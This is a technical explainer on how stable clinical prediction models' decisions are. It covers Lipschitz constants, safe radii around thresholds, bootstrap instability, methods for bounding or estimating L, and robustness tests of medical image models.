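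The decision actually flips at that point too. If the gate acts on scores of t or more, it acts on the first input along the path whose score reaches t, but not on the inputs just before it, however close they are. In the logistic model, these borderline patients form a line, because for every age there is a creatinine level (in standard deviations) at which the score is exactly 0.10.

Using a discontinuous score doesn't prevent small input changes from flipping the decision. Any path from an input the gate acts on to one it doesn't must contain a point where the decision switches, and inputs arbitrarily close together near that point get different decisions. A gate can avoid this only if it always makes the same decision, which makes it useless, or if its possible inputs have gaps. For example, a kidney rule might receive creatinine in whole numbers, with no values between 159 and 160 µmol/L.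 That gap is well below the measurement error, so it offers no practical protection. Sending borderline cases to a clinician doesn't remove the problem either, since the range of referred scores has a boundary at each end.

A guarantee can still cover every patient in a particular group. *ReplayLens* notes that if a finite set of cases contains no ties and the scores are Lipschitz, a small enough perturbation changes none of the decisions. For a single threshold, any perturbation smaller than the group's smallest margin divided by L is small enough. But the smallest margin shrinks as the group grows. If 10,000 patients had scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nearest would typically be about 0.00005 from the threshold. With L at 0.5, the guarantee would then cover all of them only for perturbations smaller than about 0.0001 standard deviations.

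### From one patient to a population

A hospital benefits more from knowing how many of its patients' decisions could flip. The flip rate is the share of patients whose decision flips under a stated perturbation, such as a repeat blood test or a change of diagnosis codes. The near-threshold share, N(δ), is the share of patients whose margin is at most δ.

L connects the two. Suppose no patient's input moves by more than ε. A patient with a margin above Lε cannot flip, so everyone who does flip has a margin of Lε or less. Therefore

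flip rate ≤ N(Lε)

*ReplayLens* derives the same limit for agents that choose among several actions, with 2L in place of L. A hospital can calculate N(δ) by counting stored scores, without testing perturbations or waiting to see which patients fall ill.

The limit is often loose. In the logistic example, suppose creatinine can move by up to a third of a standard deviation, about one typical scatter for the patient with average creatinine in the first version of the model. For changes in creatinine alone, L is 1.2/4 = 0.3, so a score can move by at most 0.1. The flip rate is then no higher than the share of patients who score between 0 and 0.20, which would be most patients on many wards. The limit is much tighter on the log-odds scale, where a score can move by at most 0.4 and only patients with probabilities between about 0.07 and 0.14 could flip.

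Even within that narrower band, most patients' decisions may stay the same. If log-odds scores are spread evenly around the threshold and each is equally likely to shift by any amount from −0.4 to 0.4, only a quarter of the patients in the band cross it. Real measurement errors have no fixed maximum. To allow for this, the hospital can pick an ε that most errors stay below and add to the limit the share of patients whose error is larger.

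The two quantities can be very different in real data. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested clinical models on seven sets of patients or survey respondents. One test re-encoded the input without changing its clinical meaning, and another moved the threshold. For 99,492 American hospital records of people with diabetes, their summary measure of flips from re-encoding was only 0.0004, but moving the threshold changed the decision for as many as 49.1% of patients.

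Moving the threshold changes the decision for exactly those patients whose scores lie between the old and new values, so the second test measures the share of patients in that range. Nearly half the patients were in it, yet re-encoding changed almost no decisions, presumably because it barely moved the scores. A perturbation that moved the scores further could have changed many more. The share was largest in a national telephone survey of 44,888 people, where moving the threshold changed up to 64.2% of decisions. That year's questionnaire had dropped its questions on blood pressure and cholesterol. A model that loses informative inputs tends to give people more similar scores, which would explain why so many fell within the range.

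### A different training sample, a different model

A decision can also flip when the patient's data stay the same but the model differs, as it would if the developer had recruited different patients to build it.

L does not limit how much a patient's score can change when the model is refitted. Suppose a second team fits the same logistic model to another sample and gets the same weights, 1.2 and 1.6, but a constant term 0.3 lower. L is still 0.5, but the patient who scored 0.13 now scores just under 0.10, and the alert disappears without any change in creatinine or age.

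Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, propose a way to measure how often a patient's classification changes when the model is rebuilt from resampled data. The developer draws at least 200 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original data, by picking patients at random with repeats allowed. The developer then repeats the original model-building steps on each sample and scores every original patient with every new model. A patient's classification instability index is the share of new models that put the patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model.

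As with changes to the input, decisions are most likely to flip for patients near the threshold, but a small training sample can also flip decisions for patients much further away. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack, using a threshold of 0.1. With 40,830 patients in the training data, the chance that another model would change the decision was small except very close to the threshold. With 500, some patients whose original score was 0.2 had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold under another model. Their scores ranged from about 0 to 0.8 across the bootstrap models. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients did not reveal this instability, since it was 0.82 for the small sample and 0.80 for the large one.

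Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, show how a developer can estimate this instability before building a model. Their example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury within 48 hours in intensive care, using nine measurements and a threshold of 10%. They assumed a logistic model in which all nine have equal weight once the continuous ones are standardised. They treated its output as each patient's true risk and calculated how far estimates would scatter around that risk for a given number of training patients. A patient's probability of misclassification is the share of those estimates that fall on the wrong side of the threshold. It serves the same purpose as the instability index, but is calculated from a formula instead of bootstrap samples.

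| | 20,413 training patients | 511 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of the 95% interval around a patient's risk | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Average probability of misclassification | 0.022 | 0.13 |
| Median probability of misclassification | 0 | 0.06 |
| Highest probability of misclassification | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The smaller sample is the minimum that the team's earlier sample-size criteria would recommend, so a developer who followed them could still have one patient in eight, on average, on the wrong side of the threshold. A typical patient with a true risk of 0.2 would have an interval from about 0.1 to 0.4. The variance in the formula is inversely proportional to the number of training patients, so interval widths should shrink roughly with the square root of that number. The larger sample is 40 times the size of the smaller one, so its intervals should be about 6.3 times narrower,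 which matches the ratio 0.17/0.027. The highest probability of being on the wrong side doesn't improve, because the classification of a patient almost exactly at the threshold is close to a coin toss at any sample size.

Averages can hide differences between groups of patients. When the team added ethnicity to the assumed model and used 795 training patients, the average probability of misclassification was 0.10 for white patients and 0.19 for Asian patients, who made up only 2% of the data.

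More training data would not stop a noisy blood test from changing the decision. Training on 20,413 patients makes the model's weights more precise, but creatinine still varies by about 5% from one sample to the next. Repeating the blood test would not show whether the model depends on its training sample, because every repeat goes through the same model.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of their models 100 times. For neural networks with many more parameters than training patients, keeping the same training sample and changing only the random numbers used in training moved individual scores about as much as drawing a new sample did. Logistic regression gave much more stable scores, often with similar overall accuracy.

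Their decision flip rate is the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about a patient, so it is not interchangeable with the instability index. If 80 of 100 retrained models flag a patient, and the original model does too, the index is 0.20 and the flip rate is 0.32.

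## Calculating or estimating the Lipschitz constant

The reliability of a safe radius depends on the value of L used to calculate it, which developers get by proof or measurement. A proof gives an upper bound on L, which keeps the safe radius valid. Measurement gives only a lower estimate, because the score may be steeper somewhere the developer didn't test. If the steepest change found is 0.4 per unit of distance, L is at least 0.4, and dividing the margin by 0.4 can overstate the safe radius. Testing more inputs can bring the estimate closer to L, but it can't rule out a steeper change elsewhere.

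### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network that estimates risk from one input, u, which is creatinine in standard deviations from the average. High and low values both raise the risk, since low creatinine can reflect muscle wasting. The first layer has two ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, u) and max(0, −u). The second layer multiplies their outputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and subtracts 2. A sigmoid turns the total into a probability:

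S(u) = sigmoid(3 · max(0, u) + 4 · max(0, −u) − 2)

The simplest upper bound is the layer product, which multiplies the stretch factors of successive steps. Luo and colleagues prove that this rule, described earlier for ReLU networks, holds for any chain of Lipschitz functions. Under ℓ2 distance, the first layer's weights of 1 and −1 stretch distances by at most √(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41. The ReLUs add no stretching. The second layer stretches distances by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the sigmoid's constant is 1/4. The upper bound is therefore √2 × 5 × 1/4 ≈ 1.77.

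The true constant is 1. When u is positive, only the first neuron is on, and the total changes by 3 per unit of u. When u is negative, only the second is on, and the total changes by 4 per unit. The steepest slope is therefore 4 × 1/4 = 1, at u = −0.5, where the score is 50%. The layer product is higher because it allows for both neurons' outputs rising together, in the proportions that the second layer weights most heavily, but in this network one output can rise only while the other falls or stays at zero.

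For a patient with u = 0.1 at a hospital that acts on scores of 0.25 or more, the score is 0.154 and the margin is 0.096. Creatinine has to rise to u = 0.300 to flip the decision, a distance of 0.200.

| Value used for L | L | Margin divided by L |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 1.77 | 0.054 |
| Exact global constant | 1.00 | 0.096 |
| Exact local constant, for inputs within 0.2 of the patient | 0.56 | 0.170 |
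| Slope at the patient's own input | 0.39 | 0.244 |

The first three radii are valid. The last is too long, because a rise of 0.22 lies inside it and flips the decision. The slope at the starting point doesn't account for the score getting steeper on the way to the threshold.

Overestimates of the constants for single steps also multiply. Setting the sigmoid's constant to 1 instead of 1/4 would raise this product from 1.77 to 7.07, and in a network with three sigmoid layers it would make the bound 64 times too large. Luo and colleagues make a similar correction for the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Its constant is 1/2, but earlier work used 1.

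### Why exact calculation is hard

Finding the exact constant above meant checking which neurons were on. A ReLU network is linear wherever the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, so before any final sigmoid it has one slope per pattern. With 250 neurons there are up to 2²⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10⁷⁵, although many never occur.

Like the search for glitches in tree ensembles, calculating L exactly is NP-hard. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that this holds even for networks with a single hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast method can approximate L to within a fixed factor for every ReLU network when the distance is ℓ∞. They also gave an exact method that represents each neuron's on-off state as a yes-or-no variable and uses an optimisation solver. The solver can rule out many on-off patterns at once, but the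 computation can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

These results concern the worst case, so a developer can still calculate L for a particular small network, or prove a bound somewhat above it. But even approximate methods can be slow. When Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) timed Virmaux and Scaman's approximate method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, it had not finished after 10 minutes on networks with five layers of 20 neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues add that the method's greedy search may return a value below L, in which case the result is not a guarantee.

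### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

LipSDP, the method that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced, uses a fact about each neuron that the layer product discards: the change in a ReLU's output always lies between zero and the change in its input. In the small network, let u change by D, the first neuron's output by p and the second's by q. The second neuron's input changes by −D, so

p(D − p) ≥ 0 and q(−D − q) ≥ 0

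Before the sigmoid, the total changes by 3p + 4q. The following identity, which anyone can check by multiplying out, limits that change:

16D² − (3p + 4q)² = 24 · p(D − p) + 32 · q(−D − q) + (4D − 3p + 4q)² + 6p²

No term on the right can be negative, so the absolute value of 3p + 4q is at most 4D. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, which gives an upper bound of 1, and this is the exact constant.

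LipSDP automates the search for such identities. A solver looks for multipliers (24 and 32 here) that make the number in place of 16 as small as possible while keeping the remainder from ever being negative. Mathematicians call the matrix of such a remainder positive semidefinite, hence the method's name. For most networks the bound is still above L, because the inequalities describe each neuron's behaviour only loosely.

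Fazlyab and colleagues also describe a more accurate version that adds constraints on pairs of neurons, and they report that its bounds almost coincide with a simple lower bound on L. However, these constraints don't always hold. They require that if one neuron's input rises by more than another's, its output must rise by at least as much. Suppose one ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1 and another's from −3 to −1. The second input rises by more, but its output stays at 0 while the first output rises by 1. A bound that relies on these constraints could therefore be below L. The LipSDP-neuron version uses only the constraints on single neurons and remains valid.

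Xu and Sivaranjani compared several methods on random ReLU networks. The table gives their bounds for networks with 10 neurons per layer, with one network per row. The first two bounds hold for all inputs. The third comes from the most accurate version of their own method and holds only within a distance of 1 from one chosen input.

| Layers | Layer product | LipSDP-neuron | ECLipsE-Gen-Local |
|---|---|---|---|
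| 5 | 21.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 106 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 1,530 | 8.3 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 12,360 | 4.9 | 16.6 |
| 25 | 564,727 | 26.2 | 0.004 |

The layer product is about four times the LipSDP bound at 5 layers and more than 21,000 times the bound at 25 layers. The layer product grows by a factor of about 1.7 per layer, close to the average stretch of the random weights. For a margin of 0.1 in the 25-layer network, the safe radius is 0.0038 with LipSDP and 0.00000018 with the layer product.

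LipSDP takes a lot of computing time. On networks with 25 layers of 60 neurons, it took 417 seconds on a laptop and gave a bound of 7.9. The fastest version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local took 0.3 seconds and gave 206, which is much looser but still far below the layer product of about 107,000. Hospital imaging models can have millions of weights, far more than any network in this comparison.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local is faster because it replaces LipSDP's single large problem with a small one for each layer, passing a summary of the earlier layers forward. It also restricts the inputs to a region around one point. At each layer, it computes the values each neuron can receive from inputs in that region, then the slopes the neuron can have over those values. In the small network, if u stays between 0.05 and 0.15, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the slope of every ReLU is known.

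This explains the 0.004 in the last row, where the network is almost flat around the chosen input. In the first row, the local bound covers far fewer inputs than the global one but is slightly larger, because solving the problem layer by layer loses some information. Both bounds are valid, so a developer can run both methods and use the smaller result.

### How much a local bound helps

Shrinking the region can bring an upper bound down until it meets a lower estimate. For a network with five layers of 128 neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani found a layer product of 67. Their local bound was 12.2 within a distance of 5 from the chosen input, 1.6 within 0.2, and 0.235 within 0.0016. The slope at the input, which is a lower estimate, was also 0.235, so the local constant for the smallest region must be 0.235. But if the inputs were in standard deviations, the typical scatter of a repeat creatinine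 test in the earlier example, a third of a standard deviation, would be about 200 times the distance of 0.0016.

A smaller region also limits the safe radius, because the bound doesn't apply to inputs outside it. Xu and Sivaranjani worked through this trade-off for 20 handwritten digit images. Their network gives each image ten scores, one per digit, and L limits the ℓ2 length of the change in the whole list. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times that length, so the safe radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by (√2 · L).

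For the first image, the gap is about 0.97. Within a region of radius 1/32, the bound on L is 47.5 and the safe radius is 0.0145. Within 1/64, the bound falls to 34.9 and the division gives 0.0197, but the region ends at 0.0156, so that is the safe radius. Within 1/128, the bound falls to 14.3, but the safe radius can't exceed 0.0078, where the region ends.

Using the best region for each image, the average safe radius was 0.0122, about six times what the layer product gave but still very small. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, brightening all 784 pixels by about 0.0004 reaches that distance, and an ordinary image file can't record a brightness change smaller than 0.0039. When Xu and Sivaranjani searched for harmful perturbations up to a size of 0.5, about 40 times the average safe radius, the network failed on only 4.25% of the test images. Most images can probably withstand far larger changes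 than the bound guarantees, though an unsuccessful search doesn't prove it.

A guarantee also depends on correct formulas and code. For tanh, another S-shaped function, the paper's formula treats the slope at whichever end of a neuron's range is closer to zero as the steepest. If the range runs from −1 to 2, this gives 0.42, but tanh is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. A bound calculated this way could be lower than L. The networks in the paper's experiments use other functions. Measured slopes are a useful check, because a single slope above a claimed upper bound proves the bound wrong.

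### A medical model with a bound for only half of it

In some networks, one component makes the bound for the whole network useless. *Improving RCT-Based Treatment Effect Estimation Under Covariate Mismatch via Calibrated Alignment* (Asiaee and Pal, 2026) combines trial data with observational data, such as health records, to estimate how much individual patients benefit from a treatment. Its neural-network version uses encoders to turn each patient's data into a list of numbers and prediction heads to turn that list into estimates. The layer products were between 0.54 and 0.95 for the heads, but Asiaee and Pal judged the encoders' bounds vacuous and did not report them.

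LayerNorm can make the Lipschitz bound very large. It subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by their spread. If the numbers are nearly equal, the spread is close to zero and the division magnifies tiny differences. Software adds a small constant ε to the variance, which limits the magnification to about 1/√ε. With a common setting of ε = 0.00001, the limit is about 316, and three such steps multiply the bound by about 32 million. Real patients' data may never produce such numbers, but a bound for all inputs has to allow for them.

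The bounds for the heads limit how far an estimate can move when the encoder's output moves, but not when a patient's creatinine changes, so they give no safe radius for a patient. Asiaee and Pal therefore describe them as diagnostics rather than certified constants for the full network, and note that architectures with constrained weights could tighten the encoder bounds.

### Measuring slopes at sampled inputs

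Where no useful bound is available, developers measure. The most direct method needs only the ability to run the model. The developer takes a patient's input x, adds a small random perturbation to get x′, and calculates the difference quotient

|S(x′) − S(x)| / d(x, x′)

The developer repeats this for many perturbations and patients and keeps the largest result. By definition, no quotient can exceed L.

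For a differentiable model, calculating the gradient is more efficient. The gradient lists the slope of the score along each input, and its size is the steepest slope at that point in any direction. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries under ℓ2 distance, and the sum of their absolute values under ℓ∞. The software that trains neural networks can calculate a gradient in about the time it takes to make a few predictions.

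The advantage over random perturbations grows with the number of inputs, because a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the steepest one. With n inputs, the slope in a random direction is typically only 1/√n of the steepest ℓ2 slope. For a scan of 512 by 512 pixels that is 1/512, and even the steepest of 1,000 random directions has only about 1/150 of the maximum slope. A developer who adds random noise to scans and sees almost no change in the score has learned little about L.

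### A ramp that sampling misses

Gradients give the steepest direction at each sampled point, but no information about the points in between. Consider a score that depends on one input between 0 and 1. It rises with a slope of 0.1, except on a ramp 0.001 wide, where it rises by 0.3. The slope there is 0.3/0.001 = 300, so L is 300.

A randomly chosen input has a 0.001 probability of landing on the ramp, so the chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If they all miss, the developer estimates L at 0.1 and calculates a safe radius of 0.5 for a patient with a margin of 0.05. If that patient is at the foot of the ramp, a change of less than 0.0002 flips the decision. About 3,000 samples would reduce the chance of missing the ramp to 5%, but the developer has no way of knowing that this is the right number.

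Difference quotients over longer distances introduce a different error. Two inputs 0.5 apart, on opposite sides of the ramp, have scores that differ by about 0.35. Their quotient, about 0.7, shows that the score changes between them but understates the ramp's slope by a factor of more than 400.

With one input, an evenly spaced grid solves the problem. If neighbouring points are 0.001 apart, at least half of the ramp lies between some pair of neighbours, so their quotient is at least 150. This grid has 1,001 points, but a grid with the same spacing for ten inputs would have about 10³⁰.

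A steep region often depends on several inputs at once, as when a tree uses creatinine only for older patients with high lactate. Random sampling is then more likely to miss it. If the ramp exists only within a tenth of the range of each of nine other inputs, a random sample lands on it with a probability of 10⁻¹². If the ramp instead crosses the full range of every other input, it fills 0.001 of the space however many inputs there are. Sampling near real patients helps where patients are common, but does little for unusual patients.

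### Searching for the steepest slope

A developer can search for a steep area instead of waiting for a random sample to land on one. The search starts at a patient's inputs and calculates how the slope would change if each one moved a little. It then takes a small step in the direction that increases the slope most, and repeats the process while staying within the chosen region. Luo and colleagues used this method to check their constants for functions such as the sigmoid.

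The search can stop at a local peak in the slope instead of the highest one. In the small network from the start of this section, a search from u = 0.1 stops at u = 0.67, where the slope is 0.75, but the steepest point is at u = −0.5, where the slope is 1. Starting from several different points makes this error less likely.

The search also needs the slope to vary smoothly. On the flat part of the ramp example, the slope is 0.1 everywhere, so the search has no direction to follow towards the ramp. A ReLU network with no final sigmoid has the same problem because its slope is constant within each on-off pattern. For such networks, developers can instead search for the perturbation that changes the score most, as Xu and Sivaranjani did with the digit images. This also answers the clinical question more directly, because if a perturbation flips the decision, the true safe distance is at most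 the size of that perturbation, whatever the value of L.

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, tries to estimate the steepest slope even when sampling misses it. It draws many batches of random inputs around one case and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve for maximum values that has an upper limit, and uses that limit as the estimate of the local constant. Unlike the plain maximum, the estimate can be higher than any sampled slope, but it can still be lower than L. If the ramp were 0.0000001 wide, there would be a 95% chance that all 500 batches of 1,000 samples missed it, and the curve would then be fitted only to slopes of 0.1. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that estimates from sampled gradients work on large networks but don't guarantee an upper bound.

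Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that CLEVER can overstate how large a perturbation a model withstands, because gradients don't reveal how sensitive some models are. Rounding is the simplest case. If the kidney rule rounds creatinine to the nearest whole number before dividing by the baseline, the score is flat between steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would then estimate L as zero and the safe radius as infinite, even though a rise from 158 to 160 µmol/L would still take a patient across the threshold. Weng's group responded with an extension that replaces the gradient of the rounding step with the gradient of a smooth substitute.

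That repair works only if the developer knows where the hidden steps are. Tree ensembles consist entirely of steps, so a model like the second Epic Sepsis Model would look perfectly stable under any gradient-based estimate, even though its L is infinite for continuous inputs. Difference quotients or a search over the splits work better for trees.

### Noise in one input at a time

The methods described so far search for the worst perturbation, which may never occur in a hospital. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, describes robustness tests that use small, plausible perturbations based on the usual sources of noise in clinical data.

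A simple test changes one input at a time. For each patient, the developer shifts creatinine by a realistic measurement error, keeps everything else fixed, and divides the change in score by the size of the shift. Repeating this for lactate, blood pressure and the other inputs gives a separate slope for each, in units that clinicians and laboratories use, and avoids combining µmol/L and mmol/L in one distance.

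For a smooth score, the separate slopes at one point can be combined. The logistic model with weights of 1.2 and 1.6 has maximum slopes of 0.3 for creatinine and 0.4 for age, so its L is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. For a score with steps, the separate slopes can miss a jump. Suppose a tree adds 0.3 to the score only when lactate is above 2 mmol/L and creatinine is above 130 µmol/L. For a patient with values of 1.9 and 128, the score doesn't change when either input alone rises slightly, but it jumps by 0.3 when both rise above these cutoffs.

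Some inputs also can't change alone. Many records contain both creatinine and an estimated kidney filtration rate, which the laboratory calculates from creatinine. If a test changes only creatinine, the two values contradict each other, and the measured slope may be too high or too low for any real patient. The developer should recalculate the filtration rate after each change to creatinine.

### Quotients from replicate pairs

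Replicate pairs, such as two blood samples taken minutes apart or two photographs of one skin lesion, avoid the need to invent perturbations. Both inputs come from the same patient at nearly the same time, so they differ in ways that ordinary care produces, including combinations nobody thought to simulate.

The developer runs the model on both of a patient's inputs, divides the difference in score by the distance between the inputs, and repeats this for every patient with a pair. For the kidney patient with readings of 158 and 162 µmol/L, the quotient equals L, because that score is a straight line when the baseline is fixed. For a curved score, the quotients vary from patient to patient.

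The distance between two samples must include every input that can differ, because omitting one can inflate the quotient when the samples are otherwise very similar. Suppose two samples have creatinine readings of 100 and 101 µmol/L and scores of 0.20 and 0.23, because lactate also differed. If the distance counts only creatinine, the quotient is 0.03 per µmol/L, which would imply that a rise of 20 µmol/L adds 0.6 to the score. If the creatinine readings were identical but the scores still differed, the quotient would be infinite. The time between samples also matters, because a difference in score may reflect real deterioration in the patient.

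Replicate pairs support a statistical guarantee about patients, though not an upper bound on L. If the largest quotient among 300 randomly chosen patients is 0.02, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar patients would have a larger one. If 1% or more did, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 59 patients, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 5% would exceed the sample maximum. Each patient should contribute one pair, because pairs from the same person are not independent.

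The change in score is often more useful than the quotient because a hospital can compare it directly with each patient's margin and count how many decisions flip, without choosing a distance. The quotient is needed to apply the result to perturbations of another size, and it is reliable for that only if the score is nearly linear over the relevant range.

### What to report with an estimated constant

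A published value of L means little without the choices behind it. Anyone reporting an empirical estimate should give the following details:

- The distance between inputs, including the units, any scaling and the treatment of missing values.
- The scale of the score, such as probability or log-odds.
- The region. In the five-layer network of Xu and Sivaranjani, the bound fell from 12.2 to 0.235 as the region shrank.
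- The method of sampling or search, with the number of samples, steps and starting points. Without these, readers can't judge how easily the method could have missed a steep region.
- The number of patients, and how the developer selected them. The largest quotient tends to rise as a study adds patients, so a maximum from 50 patients isn't comparable with one from 5,000.
- Whether the value is a maximum or a percentile. If it is the 95th percentile, one patient in twenty has a steeper score.

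The report should also say that the number is an estimate. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this for an image-generating network in *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching*. Their theorem assumes that the network's Lipschitz constant stays bounded as problems get larger. They measured a value that levelled off at about 400, which is consistent with the assumption, and they describe it as empirical, not certified.

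A usable statement for a clinical score might be: "In 300 adult inpatients, each with two blood samples taken within 10 minutes, the predicted probability changed by at most 0.004 per µmol/L of creatinine, with all other inputs unchanged; the 95th percentile was 0.002." A hospital with a threshold of 0.10 could then work out that a patient scoring 0.13 would probably keep the same decision after a change of up to 7 µmol/L.

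## Where smoothness fails in models that read medical images

A medical image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, each an input to the model, so nobody can test every possible change. Researchers have instead gathered evidence in three ways. They search for the small perturbation that does the most damage, which gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L. They add the blur and noise that cameras and scanners produce, which shows how a model usually behaves under larger changes. They also compare replicate pairs, which shows how often decisions flip in ordinary care, whatever the value of L.

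### Changes too faint for a clinician to see

Researchers have known since about 2018 that a change no clinician would notice can reverse the output of a medical image model. Random noise of the same size rarely does this. The harmful change is tailored to one model and one image, so that many tiny pixel changes all push the score in the same direction.

Small effects at many pixels can add up. Suppose a score on a 512 by 512 pixel scan changes by 0.0001 per unit of brightness at each pixel. Changing every pixel by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the score, raises it by 262,144 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or about 0.26. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.0005.

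*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) tested DenseNet121, a common image network, on worst-case perturbations of 150 images in three classes. Accuracy fell from 89.3% on the unaltered images to 62.0%, a net loss of 41 correct classifications, when no pixel changed by more than 2.1% of the brightness range (about 5 grey levels in an ordinary image file). It fell to 43.3% at a limit of 15% and to 34.7% at 30%, about what guessing would achieve. The drop at 2.1% matters more because anyone could see a change of 30%.

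Every image that flips gives a lower bound on L. The network picks the highest of several scores, so its safe radius is again the gap between scores divided by 2L. If an image had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, and a change of 0.021 in ℓ∞ distance reversed their order, L would have to be at least 0.85/(2 × 0.021), or about 20. For a scan of 512 by 512 pixels, the same change could measure up to 10.8 in ℓ2 distance, which would lower the bound to only 0.04.

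Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, have the same weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that models with standard fine-tuning did well on clean medical images but answered only about 25% to 26% of questions correctly under worst-case perturbations. With perturbed images included in training, a model that reasons before it answers fell only from 91.47% on clean images to 84.45% on perturbed ones, and a version that answers directly scored 82.27% on perturbed images. These results are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, since a better search for perturbations might find failures that this one missed.

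Consumer products are also vulnerable. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks study finds* describes a test in which a barely visible alteration to the phone's camera misled three popular apps on 50% to 80% of melanoma images.

This problem may be harder with medical images than with everyday photographs. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) compared datasets by their label sharpness, which is high when images that look alike have different labels. Medical datasets typically had sharper labels, and networks trained on datasets with sharper labels tended to lose more performance under small worst-case perturbations. The Lipschitz condition suggests why. If two scans are 2 apart in ℓ2 and their correct scores are 0.1 and 0.9, any score that gets both right has an L of at least 0.4. Some steepness is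 unavoidable because a faint spot may be the only visible sign of disease. However, the study found only a correlation, and medical and everyday datasets differ in many other ways.

A worst-case search finds a harmful change so precisely aimed that a scanner is very unlikely to produce it by accident, and the search doesn't measure how often that would happen. The result matters to a hospital that has to consider deliberate tampering. It also matters to anyone using margin/L as a guarantee, because L has to cover the worst direction even if no patient's image ever changes that way.

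### Blur, noise and poor lighting

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested more ordinary changes on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. Their measure, probabilistic robustness, is the chance that a model gives the correct label after a random perturbation of limited size:

R(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn at random and ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

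Here f(x + δ) is the label the model gives the perturbed image, y is the true label and γ is the largest perturbation allowed. The result depends on how the tester draws δ, so a model has a separate value for each type of blur or colour change.

ResNet-18, a small image network, classified 90.68% of clean images correctly. The table gives its probabilistic robustness and that of the larger ResNet-50.

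| Perturbation | ResNet-18 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20 | 40.74 |
| Defocus | 66.03 | 72.32 |
| Brightness, worse direction | 62.84 | 67.91 |
| Brightness, better direction | 76.83 | 77.03 |
| Colour saturation | 77.03 | 76.89 |

The study's text describes the measure as the chance that the prediction stays unchanged, but the formula compares the prediction with the true label, so a stable wrong answer counts as a failure. A ResNet-18 whose predictions never changed under any perturbation would score 90.68%, its accuracy on clean images, rather than 100%. Motion blur therefore accounts for a loss of about 50 points, not 60. If the clean and blurred results cover the same test images, the model must have changed its prediction on at least half of them.

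That rate is high, but it doesn't translate directly into clinical decisions, because a switch between two harmless tissue types might change nothing for the patient. The benchmark's standard images are also only 28 by 28 pixels, so a blur a few pixels long can remove much of the detail that a pathologist would use. The result also doesn't show that L is large. Blur can change pixel values a lot, and a large change in the input can move the score a lot even when L is small.

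*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the size of the change more carefully, setting the strength of each perturbation by structural similarity. This measure of how alike two images look is 1 for identical images. The mildest level kept the similarity between 0.90 and 0.98, and the harshest reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.59. The 40 perturbations included motion blur, streaks from metal implants on CT scans and uneven staining of tissue slides.

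Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model from Google, was the most accurate model on clean images but the least stable. It answered 67.0% of questions correctly on clean images and lost 36.1 points on perturbed ones. GPT-4o-mini began at 50.0% and lost about 6 points, while MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1. The largest reported loss from any single perturbation was around 8 points. This 8-point figure can't be an average over the same tests, because the three losses above would average 9 points across the five models even if the other two lost nothing. The 36.1-point loss may come only from the harsher perturbation levels.

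Some of the largest drops came from a task scored with a threshold. When Cui and colleagues asked MedGemma to draw a box around a named structure, its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the reference box was at least 0.5, so a shift from 0.52 to 0.48 would turn a success into a failure. Written captions, which they scored on a gradual scale, hardly changed. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. Their tests on outlining organs and lesions support this, since models tuned with LoRA lost 0.048 of overlap on average and fully fine-tuned models lost 0.025. But those losses are far smaller than the 43-point drop in accuracy, so the threshold probably contributed too.

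### Two photographs of one lesion

Replicate pairs contain real variation between images, so researchers don't have to decide what realistic blur looks like. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) used them to test networks that matched dermatologists at telling melanomas from harmless moles. They set the threshold at a melanoma probability of 20.9%, where their main model caught as many melanomas as dermatologists did. Of 79 lesions photographed more than once, 24 (30%) received inconsistent decisions across their photographs.

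The team also rotated and mirrored single photographs and altered their brightness and contrast. These changes flipped the decision for 16 of 101 lesions in the same dataset, although the median change in probability across three datasets was only 0.014.

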